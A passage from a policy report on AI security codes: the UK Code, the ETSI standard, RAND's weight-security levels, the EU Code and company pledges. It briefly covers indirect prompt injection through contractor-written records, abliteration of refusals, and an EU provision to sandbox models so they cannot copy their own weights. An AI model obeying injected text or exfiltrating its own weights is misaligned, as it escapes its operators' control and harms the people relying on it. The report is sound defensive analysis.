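The baseline also does not specify how much to log. ETSI's guide advises a chatbot's owner to keep details such as times and session numbers, but generally not to store full questions and answers unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting. This protects the engineers' privacy, but anyone investigating a prompt injection needs to see the text the assistant read.

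The guide's advice on changes in behaviour is weaker. Provision 12.4 recommends watching for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security. In ETSI's chatbot example, the owner takes no action because the model doesn't learn from users' questions. But the supplier can replace or retrain the model. A water company could check for such changes by asking the assistant the same test questions every week and comparing the answers.

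### End of life

Principle 13 has two provisions, and both contain requirements. An organisation that transfers training data or a model to someone else must involve the data custodians and dispose of the assets securely (13.1). When it retires a model or system, it must also involve the data custodians and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details (13.2). These steps protect against theft from forgotten copies and against carrying a security problem from an old system into a new one.

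After the water company switches off the assistant, the vendor may still hold a searchable copy of the maintenance records, the assistant's account may still have access to the live ones, and old logs may quote them. The records list which pumps fail and where, which would interest a saboteur. The company would want written confirmation from the vendor that it had deleted the data, and proof that the assistant's account was closed. The Code requires deletion of "applicable" data but does not define the term, so the contract should specify whether backups and logs count.

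### Where two careful companies could differ

Much of the baseline depends on how each organisation views its own risks. Operators weigh cost and other factors before applying controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance" (3.1.3). ETSI, for example, rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment and a low risk for one that summarises internal documents. The water company's assistant reads internal documents, so one manager could rate the risk as low. Another could rate it higher because contractors write some of the records and a wrong answer could send an engineer to the wrong valve.

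Two water companies could take the baseline seriously and still make quite different choices:

| Subject | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions (2.6) | Lets the assistant read records only | Also lets it create repair orders, after a risk assessment |
| Indirect prompt injection (3.1.3) | Rates it high and screens contractors' entries | Rates it low because the records are internal |
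| Evaluating the model (7.3) | Tests it on old fault reports | Relies on published evaluations |
| Security testing (9.2.1) | Hires independent testers | Uses its own security staff |
| Logs (12.1) | Keeps full text for a short time | Keeps times and session numbers for a year |

Both companies could truthfully say that they follow the Code. The second company has a reasonable argument for each of its choices, and its argument about logs may be better than the first company's. But its assistant can do more damage, and the company is less likely to discover a problem before an attacker does.

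The provisions are flexible because they cover both a shop's chatbot and a utility's maintenance assistant, and a fixed list of controls would be excessive for the shop or inadequate for the utility. ETSI defines "regularly", for instance, as anything from continuous or daily checks where the risk is high to annual ones where it is low. It also says that organisations can meet the provisions in ways that differ from its examples, so they don't have to adopt the specific numbers in those examples, such as fixing critical flaws in a chatbot's components within 48 hours.

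A company's tolerance for risk normally reflects how much an incident would harm the company. This is a difficulty in high-risk contexts, where much of the harm may fall on others. If a water supply fails, for example, households suffer much of the harm, but 3.1.3 does not require the operator to take that into account. A conscientious water company will do so anyway, and other laws may oblige it to, but a company that does not has not broken the Code.

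The requirement for "proportionate" protection of confidential training data and model weights (5.4.2) leaves even more to judgement. Neither text specifies whether protection should be proportionate to the developer's investment, the harm a thief could do or the cost of the defence. These could justify very different levels of protection for a model that was cheap to train but dangerous if stolen. ETSI's guide has no separate measures for this provision and refers to its general advice on encryption, access controls and alerts for unusual activity. Elsewhere it gives the example of a language model provider that keeps weights in isolated storage. A model company that used only encryption and access controls could also claim to comply, although later codes for frontier developers go further.

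The recommendation on independent testers has a similar effect. The vendor's staff may know the assistant better than outsiders do, but they may also share the assumptions that led to its flaws, so a buyer who cares about this has to ask who did the testing.

Deciding what is proportionate requires expertise, and many operators have little. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which held a workshop on the Code with people from government, industry and academia, reported that many organisations already using AI lack awareness of its security risks or the technical capacity to assess them. Participants also warned that a year-old risk assessment might already be out of date. A model company can employ specialists to make these decisions, but a regional water company may have a small security team that has never tested a language model and would probably rely on the vendor's advice.

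ETSI announced in January 2026 that a further report would apply the standard to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Its planned subjects include deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and confidentiality. The material on confidentiality could help the water company, though the report will only be guidance.

### Differences between the British and European texts

The European standard changes little of substance, and ETSI's definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". The most useful addition links the roles to the EU AI Act. A developer can be a "provider" under the Act, and a system operator can be a "deployer", or a provider if it changes the system. A water company in the EU that modifies its assistant would therefore have reason to check whether it has taken on a provider's legal duties. The definition of a system operator also now includes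 ongoing maintenance, so a contractor that maintains the assistant but didn't install it would count as one.

ETSI left out the British table of examples, including the entry for firms that only sell models. These firms still don't fit the definition of a developer or an operator, so the result is probably the same, but they can no longer cite the entry as confirmation. The British text also opens principle 10 with a general recommendation to consider testing before deployment, which ETSI turned into a note. The separate requirement for operators to test before deployment is the same in both.

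The UK government promised to update its Code to mirror the European standard, EN 304 223. In January 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) reported that the update would come "soon", but the Code's web page, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed none in May 2026. The delay makes little practical difference to a British company, since the two texts have nearly the same provisions. A company starting now would do better to work from the European text, because the department responsible for the Code is, according to techUK, encouraging industry to adopt it.

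## Stricter security for frontier models and critical infrastructure

Installing security updates promptly protects a company well against criminals who scan the internet for out-of-date software, but it doesn't protect against an intelligence service that exploits a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about and so has not fixed. A company could therefore follow every provision of a baseline code and still lose its model weights to a foreign state.

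A state is unlikely to use a zero-day exploit against a shop's chatbot. A frontier model is a much better target, because a thief avoids the cost of training it and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less for about every 750 words.

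A baseline also lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept. RAND's researchers thought this reasonable when poor security would mainly hurt the organisation itself, but saw a problem when it could hurt everyone else. Companies left to themselves "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires, so the researchers matched particular security measures to particular attackers.

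### RAND's five security levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists. They sorted attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as guessing passwords, bribing an employee and breaking in with weapons. With the experts' help, they estimated how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They generally assigned defences against a method to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could realistically use it.

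| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login; basic access controls; encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on personal devices; monitoring of all copies; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and malicious insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying hard; approval of sensitive actions by several people; an insider threat programme |
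| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; isolated storage for weights; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; strict limits on who may supply hardware and software |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. SL4 and SL5 both address attacks by states, but SL5 assumes more effort by the attacker. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers could mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, and that they reserve SL5-type operations for a handful of targets. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may already know how to get through several of them.

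The hardware limit at SL4 works because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while the text it produces is tiny. If the only connection out of the storage system carried one megabit per second, two terabytes would take about six months to leave, while a page of text would take a fraction of a second. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work.

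The experts largely accepted the measures for SL1 and SL2, quibbled over the details of SL3, and disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, including a state, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The lists for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgements. Nobody has shown that a company that follows them will keep out a determined state, and RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time.

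A company also can't make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. If it has excellent network security but has forgotten a copy of the model weights on an old server, a thief could steal that copy.

RAND's match between attackers and security measures may become outdated, because it is based on what attackers could do in 2024 and AI is making weaker attackers stronger. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave the example of somebody who used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also expects AI models to help attackers with fewer resources. If criminal gangs acquire a supply of zero-days, some of the measures that RAND listed under SL4 will be needed against them too.

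RAND did not say which models need which security level. It offered its lists as a starting point for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Others must decide how much protection a model should have, and the EU Code leaves much of that decision to the developer.

### The EU Code's security measures

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to ensure "the cyber and physical security of their models", according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act does not say how, but the Safety and Security chapter of the EU Code gives more detail. The chapter is for the "small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

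Each company that signs sets its own Security Goal. Every goal must cover roughly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but the final text does not require SL3 or any other level. A goal of stopping "insiders" could therefore mean stopping a disgruntled employee or a spy who took the job to steal the weights, and the spy is much harder to stop.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list the specific measures in an appendix. To protect stored weights, a company has to:

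- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- set up alerts in case somebody copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use, into memory that does not keep them
- restrict entry to data centres and inspect them regularly for intruders and unauthorised devices.

Most people and programs that use weights do so through an interface, such as the software that passes a question to the model and returns the answer. The company must explicitly authorise each person and program and check the list at least every six months. Its security team must review the interface software for flaws, or the company can use automated reviews instead. The company must also make it harder to extract weights through the interface, for example by limiting the rate of output, and keep down the number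 of people who can bypass these protections.

The measures against insiders include background checks on anyone who has, or might reasonably get, access to the weights, training in how to recognise and report threats, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. The appendix also treats the model as a possible insider. A company has to run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere. It must also check training data for signs of tampering. The UK Code has no comparable provision on models copying their own weights.

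Companies can replace any of these measures with an equivalent alternative. For instance, the appendix calls for storing encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip. A company that keeps its keys in other secure hardware could argue that a thief who copied the encrypted files still couldn't read them. This flexibility is sensible, since laboratories have very different computer systems and a fixed list would soon be out of date. It also requires the AI Office, which receives the company's justification, to have enough expertise to spot a bad substitute.

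The chapter and RAND's lists have many measures in common, but they differ in how firmly they call for them:

| Subject | EU Code | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Outside security reviews | If the company's own expertise is inadequate | Mandatory from SL2, with an elite outside team that simulates attacks from SL3 |
| Zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network) | Required, with no set standard | Required at every level, to a standard that rises up to SL4 |
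| Confidential computing (hardware that hides data even from the machine's administrator) | "As appropriate" | From SL4, when available |
| Tests of employees' integrity | Periodic | Occasional, from SL4 |
| Independent layers of defence | No set number | Two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5 |

A company that did everything in the appendix would nominally meet most of SL2, much of SL3 and a few parts of SL4. The weakest point is outside review. RAND's experts largely agreed that even a company defending itself against ordinary professional hackers should have its security reviewed by outsiders. The EU Code lets a company skip this review if it concludes that its own staff are good enough, but staff who have overlooked a weakness are in a poor position to judge whether they are.

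The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A developer's duties towards an older model can therefore end when a rival publishes the weights of a better one. Companies can also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable during development. They don't have to guard an early, weak version like a finished product, but the protection must be ready before the model becomes worth stealing.

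Outsiders may learn little about signatories' security. Signatories describe their Security Goal and measures to the AI Office in a report on each model, due by the time the model goes on the market. According to CSET, they have to publish summaries only if the model could pose more risk than models already on the EU market, and even then only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risk. CSET still thought the chapter as a whole went far beyond industry practice in mid-2025.

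### What developers say about their own level

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), a review, quotes the "ASL-3 Security Standard" from Anthropic's public framework, which applies to models above a certain level of risk. Under the standard, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights by activist hackers, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

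This standard is close to RAND's SL3 but also covers less determined efforts by states. It excludes a state that develops a new method of attack specifically to get into Anthropic. The company expected to need a higher standard against state-level theft later, especially if progress accelerated dramatically. The reviewers complained that Anthropic gave only a vague idea of the resources it would put into security and no measurable threshold. Outsiders can therefore tell which attackers the company worries about, but not whether "highly protected" means one attack in ten would succeed or one in a thousand.

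In May 2025, Thiergart said that no laboratory's position on RAND's scale was public. Thiergart's personal estimate was that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops. SL2 prohibits this, so any laboratory where it happened had not finished that level.

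This estimate is one person's impression, and laboratories may have improved their security since then. Thiergart helps to lead a group that campaigns for much stronger security, which might make the estimate too pessimistic, but the work also involves regular contact with the laboratories' security staff. If the estimate was roughly right, a typical frontier developer in 2025 could keep out ordinary hackers, was still working on defences against insiders and organised crime, and could not have stopped a serious attempt by a state.

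### Preparing for the strongest attackers

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit body that includes security engineers from frontier laboratories, data-centre companies and government specialists, published a first draft of a standard for the highest security level in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Its contributors include the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, although they do not necessarily endorse the whole text.

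The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights are kept in even more isolated "enclaves" within it, each in a single building. Only tested, digitally signed software can run there. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if every other protection fails. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. Where the network links two sites, the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one would not expose it by itself.

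Much of this isn't possible yet. Some protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the computer that hosts them, so an attacker who controls that computer might get around them, and commercial chip makers do not design their chips to resist physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. They also say that nobody can reliably detect malicious training data from a sophisticated attacker. The limits on moving data could also rule out training a model across several sites, which would be a serious disadvantage for a company racing its rivals.

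It is also unclear how a company could offer an SL5 model to customers over the internet. RAND made an exception for models in commercial use, and Thiergart asked in 2025 whether customers could use an SL5 model at all. The draft is mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. Such a laboratory would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it would lose less revenue by isolating the model.

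The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It does not call on them to adopt SL5 now. This is a reasonable way to limit the burden, because secure buildings and new chips take years while many other measures do not. But each company would still decide which of its models are dangerous enough to need SL5, and when.

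The draft is an "overlay" on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists only what a company must add to the catalogue or change. American federal agencies have to use SP 800-53, and many private organisations with high security needs choose to, so their staff would not have to learn a new system. In August 2025, NIST announced a plan to write its own overlays for AI systems, including one for developers. These would address AI security in general, not the theft of frontier models by states.

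Even if a laboratory protects its model's weights, a rival that learns how the laboratory trained the model may be able to build its own. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five-level approach to such knowledge and finds 44 ways to steal it. A thief could learn some insights from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so a limit on outgoing data would not protect them. Thiergart described an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

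### AI in critical infrastructure

RAND's levels cover only the theft of model weights, which is rarely the main worry for a company that supplies water or power. The greater danger is that a person or machine acts on an AI system's wrong output. If the water company from the earlier example let its assistant open valves, the assistant could cause a flood even if its weights were perfectly protected. The company needs rules about where to use AI, who checks it, and what happens when it fails.

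The US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework for AI in critical infrastructure on 14 November 2024. It followed findings by the department's AI Safety and Security Board, whose members came from AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society. *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a notice from the Homeland Security Digital Library, lists five groups that needed clear guidance: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) considered the framework more targeted and practical than earlier federal guidance.

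The American framework differs from the UK Code mainly in giving cloud and computing providers their own role. A model company often rents its computers, and the firm that owns them controls the building, the machines and much of the network. The American framework also gives responsibilities to government and civil society, which the UK Code treats mainly as outsiders. All of these responsibilities are voluntary, so a water company that wants its cloud provider to do its part still has to put that in the contract.

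The framework's current status is unclear. The department meant it to be a "living document", according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024), a notice from a security network for water companies. The law firm Alston & Bird explained that it was also supposed to complement the 2023 White House commitments and President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The revocation did not automatically cancel the framework's voluntary recommendations, and operators can still use them, but the department may not be keeping them up to date.

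More recent advice deals with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. CISA, the American agency for cyber security and infrastructure, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. It wrote the document with the FBI, the National Security Agency and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain.

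CISA and its partners give two examples of failures that don't require an attacker. In the first, a model of an industrial process drifts over time. For example, a system that learned how a treatment plant behaves when its pumps were new may make less accurate predictions as they wear out. In the second, AI leads to a safety process being bypassed. For example, an AI controller with the wrong permissions could override a device that shuts off a pump when the pressure gets too high. The UK Code addresses some of this, but only recommends that operators watch for changes in a model's behaviour. That may be enough for a chatbot, but a plant whose model is drifting could harm people before anyone looks at the logs.

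Operators also face state attackers, whether or not they use AI. RAND cited a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could already penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US infrastructure. An AI system that controls equipment would give such an intruder another way to cause damage.

The 2025 guidance appears to be current, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* was still online in August 2026. The guidance is advice, so operators don't have to follow it unless a regulator or a law requires the same thing.

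## Who signs, who stays out, and why

Nearly all the leading American developers have signed at least the security chapter of the EU Code. It is much harder to tell who follows the UK Code, because there is nothing to sign. Companies have also signed several looser pledges in 2026, some of which hardly mention security.

### The EU Code

On 1 August 2025, Euronews reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The European Commission now lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It is unclear why this total of 22 is four lower than the first count. Some companies may have merged or withdrawn, or the Commission may have counted differently at first.

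The number of signatories is a poor measure of security, because the security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, can sign the whole Code and probably never has to follow the measures for protecting model weights. The signatures that matter most for security are those of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and a few others. Meta is the main American developer that has not signed, and none of the major Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, has signed either.

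In July 2025, after the Commission published the final text, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the company would not sign because the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The complaint about going beyond the Act has some basis, since the Code's security measures are much more specific. The complaint about legal uncertainty is harder to accept, because Meta has the same duties under the Act whether or not it signs. Meta may simply have preferred to choose its own methods.

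xAI objected mainly to the copyright provisions, which it called an overreach, and said that other parts of the Code would harm innovation. It will have to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way. On security, however, it has promised as much as Google or OpenAI. This suggests that the security measures were not what put xAI off, and Kaplan did not single them out either.

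The Chinese developers do not seem to have explained their absence. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a promise to protect those weights from theft would mean little.

### The UK Code

There appears to be no public list of organisations that follow the UK Code. The British government could create one, since it already has one for its separate code on software security. As of February 2026, DSIT's *Software Security Ambassadors Scheme* had 13 signatories outside government, including Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Lloyds Banking Group and Santander. The software suppliers among them have a year to put a senior person in charge of following the software code, and to publish either a self-assessment or an outside verification. The buyers promise to include that code in their procurement policies.

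Only thirteen suppliers have promised to publish their assessments, but anyone can check whether they have done so. A company that claims in a sales brochure to follow the UK Code has not promised to publish an assessment, so a customer who wants evidence has to ask for it.

The best available figures come from a survey of 50 firms that sell AI security services, such as testing a client's chatbot for weaknesses. Pye Tait Consulting, a research firm, ran the survey between November 2025 and January 2026, and DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (July 2026) reports the results. Of the firms surveyed, 92% knew of the UK Code and 48% knew it in detail. Half referred to the Code or the matching European standard when creating or selling their services.

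These results are weak evidence of whether anyone follows the Code. It is addressed to the organisations that build and run AI systems, but the survey covered firms that sell security to them. A security firm can know the Code thoroughly even if most of its clients have never heard of it. It also has a commercial reason to mention the Code, because clients who want to meet the provisions may need to hire outside help.

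Even as a measure of what security firms know, 92% is probably too high. Participation was voluntary, so firms already interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Pye Tait named the Code when asking about awareness, and some people will say they have heard of an official document when they are only fairly sure. As many as 86% said they knew of the European standard, although ETSI adopted it about two weeks after the survey began. Some may have been thinking of the technical specification from the previous April. The 48% who claimed detailed knowledge may be a better guide.

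Pye Tait also asked what would help or encourage the firms to expand their services. The most common answer was more demand from clients, at 70%, and 51% chose legislation. Among the 200 firms in a parallel survey on software security, 33% mentioned client demand and 55% mentioned legislation, so sellers of AI security seem to have more trouble finding buyers. About half of the security providers said interest was low when clients thought their existing protection was sufficient, or underestimated how likely or damaging a breach would be.

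### The Cyber Resilience Pledge

Large British companies have shown little enthusiasm for the Cyber Resilience Pledge of July 2026, a much simpler promise that covers cyber security in general, not AI. Signatories agree to make cyber security a responsibility of the board, register for a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre, and take a risk-based approach to requiring their suppliers to have Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate.

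The Record's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* reports that the pledge had 70 founding signatories. Fewer than 15 were in the FTSE 350, the UK's 350 largest listed companies. That is less than 5% of the index, although ministers had written to the chair and chief executive of every company in it eight months earlier.

Some large companies may have thought the pledge too basic for them. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, considered the turnout low but told The Record that most FTSE 350 companies probably met an equivalent standard already. Many hold certificates that involve far more controls than Cyber Essentials. If MacColl is right, a personal letter from a minister was not enough to get these companies to sign, even when signing would have required little of them. The low turnout would then not mean that they have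 poor security.

The signatories included several small security consultancies, which gain business when other companies take the pledge seriously. One of them, Nexor, is also an ambassador for the software code.

### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The published lists of signatories differ. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the civil society groups and one company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Canadian government said the Call was still open to new signatories, which explains the additions but not Sakana AI's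 absence.

The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The wording of the call differs between countries' versions. The French text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists four areas that need immediate results: transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Dutch text lists the same four, but the Canadian one leaves out verification.

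Developers' firmest promise is to have a way of shutting down any model they control, including during training and internal use. They also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. All the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this commitment requires depends on how demanding each country's standards are, and it requires nothing in a country that has none.

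Other passages are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that now lets outsiders see very little could argue that it already does this. Developers also "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, but they don't promise any specific action. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information quickly about serious cyber incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

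The Paris Call does not mention the theft of model weights, so on that point it is less demanding than the White House pledge of 2023.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. It contains no penalties, deadlines or shared limits on risk, so each company can still decide for itself when a model is too dangerous to build or release. CeSIA had wanted governments to go much further. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), it joined two other groups in calling for limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

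Macron described the outcome more favourably, saying that the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent evaluation, sharing alerts about serious incidents, and the responsibility of developers. That overstates the agreement, since the American government took part but did not sign. Some groups that work on AI risk signed the Call, including SaferAI, Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero, and AI Safety Connect, which had called for limits with CeSIA only weeks earlier. One argument for signing is that governments can't agree on a limit until they can compare test results, and the Call commits its signatories to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. But CeSIA is right that the Call doesn't restrain anyone yet.

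### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles are ten statements about how people should develop and use AI. They came out of a meeting that King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland in September 2026 and the confidential discussions that followed. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, ran the talks and published the principles on 4 December.

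The principles are very general. ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes one requirement, that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The principles also require that humans always remain in control and that developers address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks". The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions neither cyber security nor the theft of models.

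It is also unclear whether any company has signed the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* cites a BBC report that the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Ditchley Foundation refers instead to "participants" from these companies and Amazon who contributed to the principles. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) likewise describes the principles as "developed with" the companies. In Ditchley's announcement, George Osborne of OpenAI says the company "welcomes" the principles, which is not a commitment to follow them.

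Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that the principles are voluntary and carry no penalties, but that people could later quote them at the companies. That may be hard when the wording is vague, since almost any developer can argue that its model is "safe by design". A specific promise, such as keeping weights off personal laptops, would be easier to quote at a company that broke it.

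Ditchley responds that it wanted to state values by which people could judge their choices, and never meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Some supporters also accept that most of the work remains to be done. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage and by testing systems as they change.

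The table shows where some of the main developers stand on the EU Code and the two most recent pledges. For the Dumfries House Principles, it shows only which companies Ditchley named as participants.

| Company | EU Code | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | Not on the lists | Took part |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Google | Signed | Not on the lists | Took part, through Google DeepMind |
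| Meta | Refused | Not on the lists | Not named |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| Mistral AI | Signed | Signed | Not named |
| Nvidia | Not on the list | Not on the lists | Took part |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Took part |
| xAI | Security chapter only | Not on the lists | Not named |

Google's record is the most puzzling. It signed the EU Code, the most demanding of the three, and took part in the King's discussions, but stayed out of the Paris Call. It does not seem to have said why.

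### What makes a company sign

A company that signs a code takes on some work and gives its critics commitments they can criticize it for breaking, so it usually wants something in return. Companies rarely explain in full why they sign or decline, and the evidence is much better for some incentives than for others.

The EU Code offers the most concrete reward for signing. The European Commission says that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code consistently. Membership could be valuable because so much depends on what counts as an adequate substitute for a listed measure. The best evidence that companies weigh these benefits against what the Code demands is xAI's decision to sign only the part on safety and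 security, whose terms it accepted, and prove compliance separately for the rest. Google signed the whole Code despite its complaints about the drafting.

Customers can get companies to follow a code they would otherwise ignore. If a bank puts a security code in its contracts, its suppliers must follow it or lose the business. Just under half of the security providers in DSIT's surveys said that contractual obligations were one reason clients came to them, and over half mentioned regulatory requirements. Larger providers mentioned both more often. But the clients' main concern was protecting themselves against breaches and disruption, which they can do without following any code. There is no clear case yet of a developer adopting the UK Code because a customer insisted.

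Governments are customers too, and they can favour suppliers that sign. Of the 70 founding signatories of the Cyber Resilience Pledge, 20 were strategic suppliers to the British government. The government had invited them to sign through a separate charter for companies that deliver critical services. It did not tell The Record whether a supplier that refused would find it harder to win contracts, but a company that depends on government work might well sign to avoid that risk.

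Insurance could work in a similar way. An insurer could charge a company less for cyber cover if it followed a recognised code, or refuse to pay after a breach if the company had falsely claimed to follow one. This is plausible for a water company or a shop, which might buy such cover anyway, but no company seems to have said that insurance influenced its decision to sign any of these texts. Insurance would probably matter less to frontier developers, because insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing cover for the theft of a leading model.

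Reputation probably explains much of the interest in the Dumfries House Principles. Andrew Rogoyski, of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, told the Associated Press that there was "a certain sort of cachet to coming to Buckingham Palace". James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, said the gathering would not have been possible without the King. Such an invitation can bring rivals together, but a company can enjoy the publicity without changing how it protects its models. Reputation may also have been one reason Marks & Spencer signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge, a year after a cyber attack cost it hundreds of millions of pounds. The attack itself could equally have persuaded its managers to take security more seriously.

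Finally, companies may sign because they hope to avoid or at least influence a law. MacColl described a common pattern in British cyber policy, in which the government moves from consultation to a code, then a voluntary pledge, and finally regulation. If too few companies sign, ministers can argue that the voluntary approach has failed. Companies therefore benefit as a group when many sign, but each one gains if the others sign and it doesn't have to. The FTSE 350 companies behaved much as one would expect given those incentives. They may also have felt little urgency, since Parliament was still debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and The Record reported that enforcement was not expected before 2028.

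## Whether signatories do what they promised

The most direct evidence on whether AI companies keep voluntary promises comes from a study of the 2023 White House commitments. By the end of 2024, the 16 signatories had published evidence that they were doing about half of what they had promised overall, and about one sixth of what they had promised on protecting model weights. The UK Code can't be studied this way because it has no signatories. The closest substitute is surveys in which British businesses describe their own security.

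### The White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the pledge. The promise on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme for detecting insider threats, and gives access only to staff whose jobs require it. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it was keeping that part of the promise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

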